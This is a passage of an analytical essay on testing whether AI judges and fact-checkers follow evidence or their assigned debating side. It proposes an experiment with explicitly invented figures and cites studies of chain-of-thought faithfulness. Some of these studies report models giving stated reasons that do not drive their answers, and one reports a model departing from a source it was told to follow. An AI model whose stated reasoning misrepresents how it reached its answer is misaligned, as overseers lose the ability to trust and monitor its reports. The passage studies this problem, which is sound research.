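The salt-flat answer resembles DeepSeek-V3.2's change of standard on biomarkers in the heart-damage case. But PROClaim had told DeepSeek-V3.2 to switch sides, whereas a reversed question assigns no side, so a change of standard in response to one counts against the model. A tester could ask PROClaim's judges whether heart damage is associated with COVID-19, then give fresh copies the same documents and ask whether the two are unrelated. A judge that answered yes to both could not be following the documents.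 Consistent answers would prove much less, because a model that ignored the documents and answered from memory would also be consistent.

### Do the stated reasons do any work?

A model can also give consistent answers for reasons other than the ones it states. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests this by cutting off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and asking for an answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model probably reached its conclusion before writing the rest. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the reasoning with a row of dots. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task.

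The stated reasons may still be true, because a model can work out an easy answer before it writes anything and then explain it correctly. A more informative test changes the thing that supposedly caused the answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of experiment. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 runs about the range of random numbers that a short piece of code produces. An investigating model proposed that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, and renamed them "a" and "b". The error then occurred in 1 of 30 runs. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

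Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models' own explanations. Llama-3.1-8B chose among six films, and its stated reason for rejecting one was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the director's death, the model chose that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change the choice. Across many such cases, adding the missing fact changed choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence did for one group of three small models, but not clearly for a second group. Stated reasons seem to have some effect on choices in some models, so a tester has to check each model.

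A tester could ask each judge in PROClaim to name the study that mattered most to its vote and one that hardly mattered, then reverse the first study's finding in one run and the second's in another. If both changes had the same effect on the vote, the judge's explanation would be wrong. Users can't count on developers to have run such checks. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' stated reasoning is faithful.

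### A combined experiment

A tester has to vary both the evidence and the assigned side in one experiment to compare their influence. The tester starts with a claim and two pools of evidence, and nobody searches for new documents. The original pool favours the claim. The reversed pool contains the same studies with their findings changed so that it opposes the claim just as strongly.

An agent then argues for the claim, argues against it, or summarises the documents without taking a side. With two pools, this makes six runs per claim, each in a fresh context. After each run, the tester asks two copies of the agent how probable the claim is given the documents, without mentioning a contest or a judge. One copy can still see the speeches from the run, while the other has had its state reset and sees only the documents. This gives twelve neutral verdicts per claim, and the tester would repeat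 the procedure over many claims.

Two measures summarise the verdicts. If P is the probability that the model gives the claim, then:

evidence effect = P with the original documents − P with the reversed documents

role effect = P after arguing for the claim − P after arguing against it

The tester keeps everything else the same in each comparison and averages the results. The table gives invented figures for the copies that can still see their speeches. Each cell lists, in order, the probabilities (in per cent) after the agent argued for the claim, after it took no side and after it argued against the claim.

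| Agent | Original documents | Reversed documents | Evidence effect | Role effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-follower | 88, 85, 82 | 18, 15, 12 | 70 points | 6 points |
| Advocate | 85, 55, 25 | 75, 45, 15 | 10 points | 60 points |
| Stuck agent | 92, 90, 88 | 88, 86, 84 | 4 points | 4 points |

The evidence-follower's average rating of the claim is 85% with the original documents and 15% with the reversed ones, so its evidence effect is 70 points. With either set, it rates the claim 6 points higher after arguing for it than after arguing against it, so its role effect is 6 points. The advocate could do as well as the evidence-follower in a role-switching test, but here their results are nearly opposite. The stuck agent rates the claim highly whatever it reads and whichever side it argues.

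The reset copies all see the same input, whatever role came before, so a role effect among them beyond random variation would mean that the reset had failed. They also help to identify an agent anchored by its own speeches. Such an agent would look like the advocate in runs where it argued a side and can still see its speeches. After a reset, it would respond to the documents like the evidence-follower, whereas the true advocate would still largely ignore them.

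The speeches are likely to matter, because in Qian's debates Qwen3.8-27B assigned its eventual choice a probability of 45.9% when given only the question, and 93.0% once its own first answer was in the context.

Changes in probabilities this close to 100% can look small, so a logarithmic scale can help. *Search From the Start* (2026) uses one to measure how far a model follows altered documents. For example, it changes Einstein's birth year from 1879 to 1889 and records the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two years. For a claim that is either true or false, the equivalent is the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Falls from 98% to 90% and from 60% to 52% are both 8 points, but in log-odds the first is about five times as large.

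The two effects may also depend on each other. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), models assigned to criticise a political statement never kept to that role when a fact-check supported the statement. If an agent told to argue against a claim ends up defending it, the experiment will underestimate the role effect. The tester should therefore check that each speech argues for the assigned side, and report the role effect for each evidence pool as well as the average.

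A third evidence pool, with the studies reworded but their findings unchanged, would show how much of the evidence effect comes from the editing itself. Varying the strength of the evidence would also be useful, because a bigger evidence effect isn't always better. A model that goes from 85% to 15% because of one small, badly designed study is giving that study too much weight.

### Memory, suspicion and "genuine reasoning"

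A model may already know the right answer. In another part of their study, Xie and colleagues had models judge real US Supreme Court cases in which one lawyer's argument misstated a procedural fact. The models could also read the official record, which was correct. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings repeated the error. The models may have checked the record or remembered the cases.

Asking a model for a verdict before showing it any documents would reveal what it already believes. A tester can also use invented drugs, as Kumaran and colleagues used invented cities, or trials published after the model's training ended. But a model has no settled belief about an invented drug, so these cases can't show whether evidence would overcome one. A good test would include both familiar and unfamiliar claims and report the results separately.

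Altered documents can also look false or fail to support the verdict the tester intended. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), human reviewers checked 100 altered documents and found 92% plausible and free of obvious signs of editing, and 88% consistent with the intended verdict. When a model appears to ignore one of the other 12%, the tester may be wrong about what the document supports.

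Even a perfect edit can contradict what a model learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the reasoning of a Claude Sonnet model on tasks that required it to be faithful to a source. With one set of sources, 65% of the reasoning traces contained an argument that the source was misinformation before the model departed from it. This is a failure if the task is to report what the source says. But when a model has to judge whether a vaccine is safe, it is reasonable to distrust an abstract that contradicts decades of research, and a small evidence effect could reflect good judgement.

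A tester can avoid this by leaving the documents alone and changing which real studies are in the pool. Real studies disagree about many medical claims, as the two autopsy papers show. But they also differ in size, method and date, so the tester has less control over what changed.

These experiments also can't settle every question about whether a model is really reasoning. A simple program that counts the abstracts on each side and converts the count into a probability would show a large evidence effect and no role effect. Changing the sizes of the studies while keeping the count at three to one would expose this program, but not a slightly better one that multiplies each finding by the number of patients. A tester could then vary the quality of the methods, but each variation rules out another shortcut without proving that none is left. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit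 in their own test. They describe consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for a model's stated reasoning to match its internal computation.

Examining a model's internal activity might eventually help, but the results so far are discouraging. Karvonen and colleagues gave a model three tools for interpreting another model's internal activity and had it predict which changes to a prompt would alter that model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions better than reading the transcript alone.

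Experiments like these can provide good evidence for or against "genuine reasoning" if the term means that a model's conclusions respond to the relevant features of the evidence, including in unfamiliar cases. The term can also mean a particular kind of process inside the model, which behaviour alone may never establish. Someone deciding whether to trust a fact-checker's verdict on a drug mostly needs the first kind of reasoning, because they care whether the verdict would have been different if the trials had come out differently.
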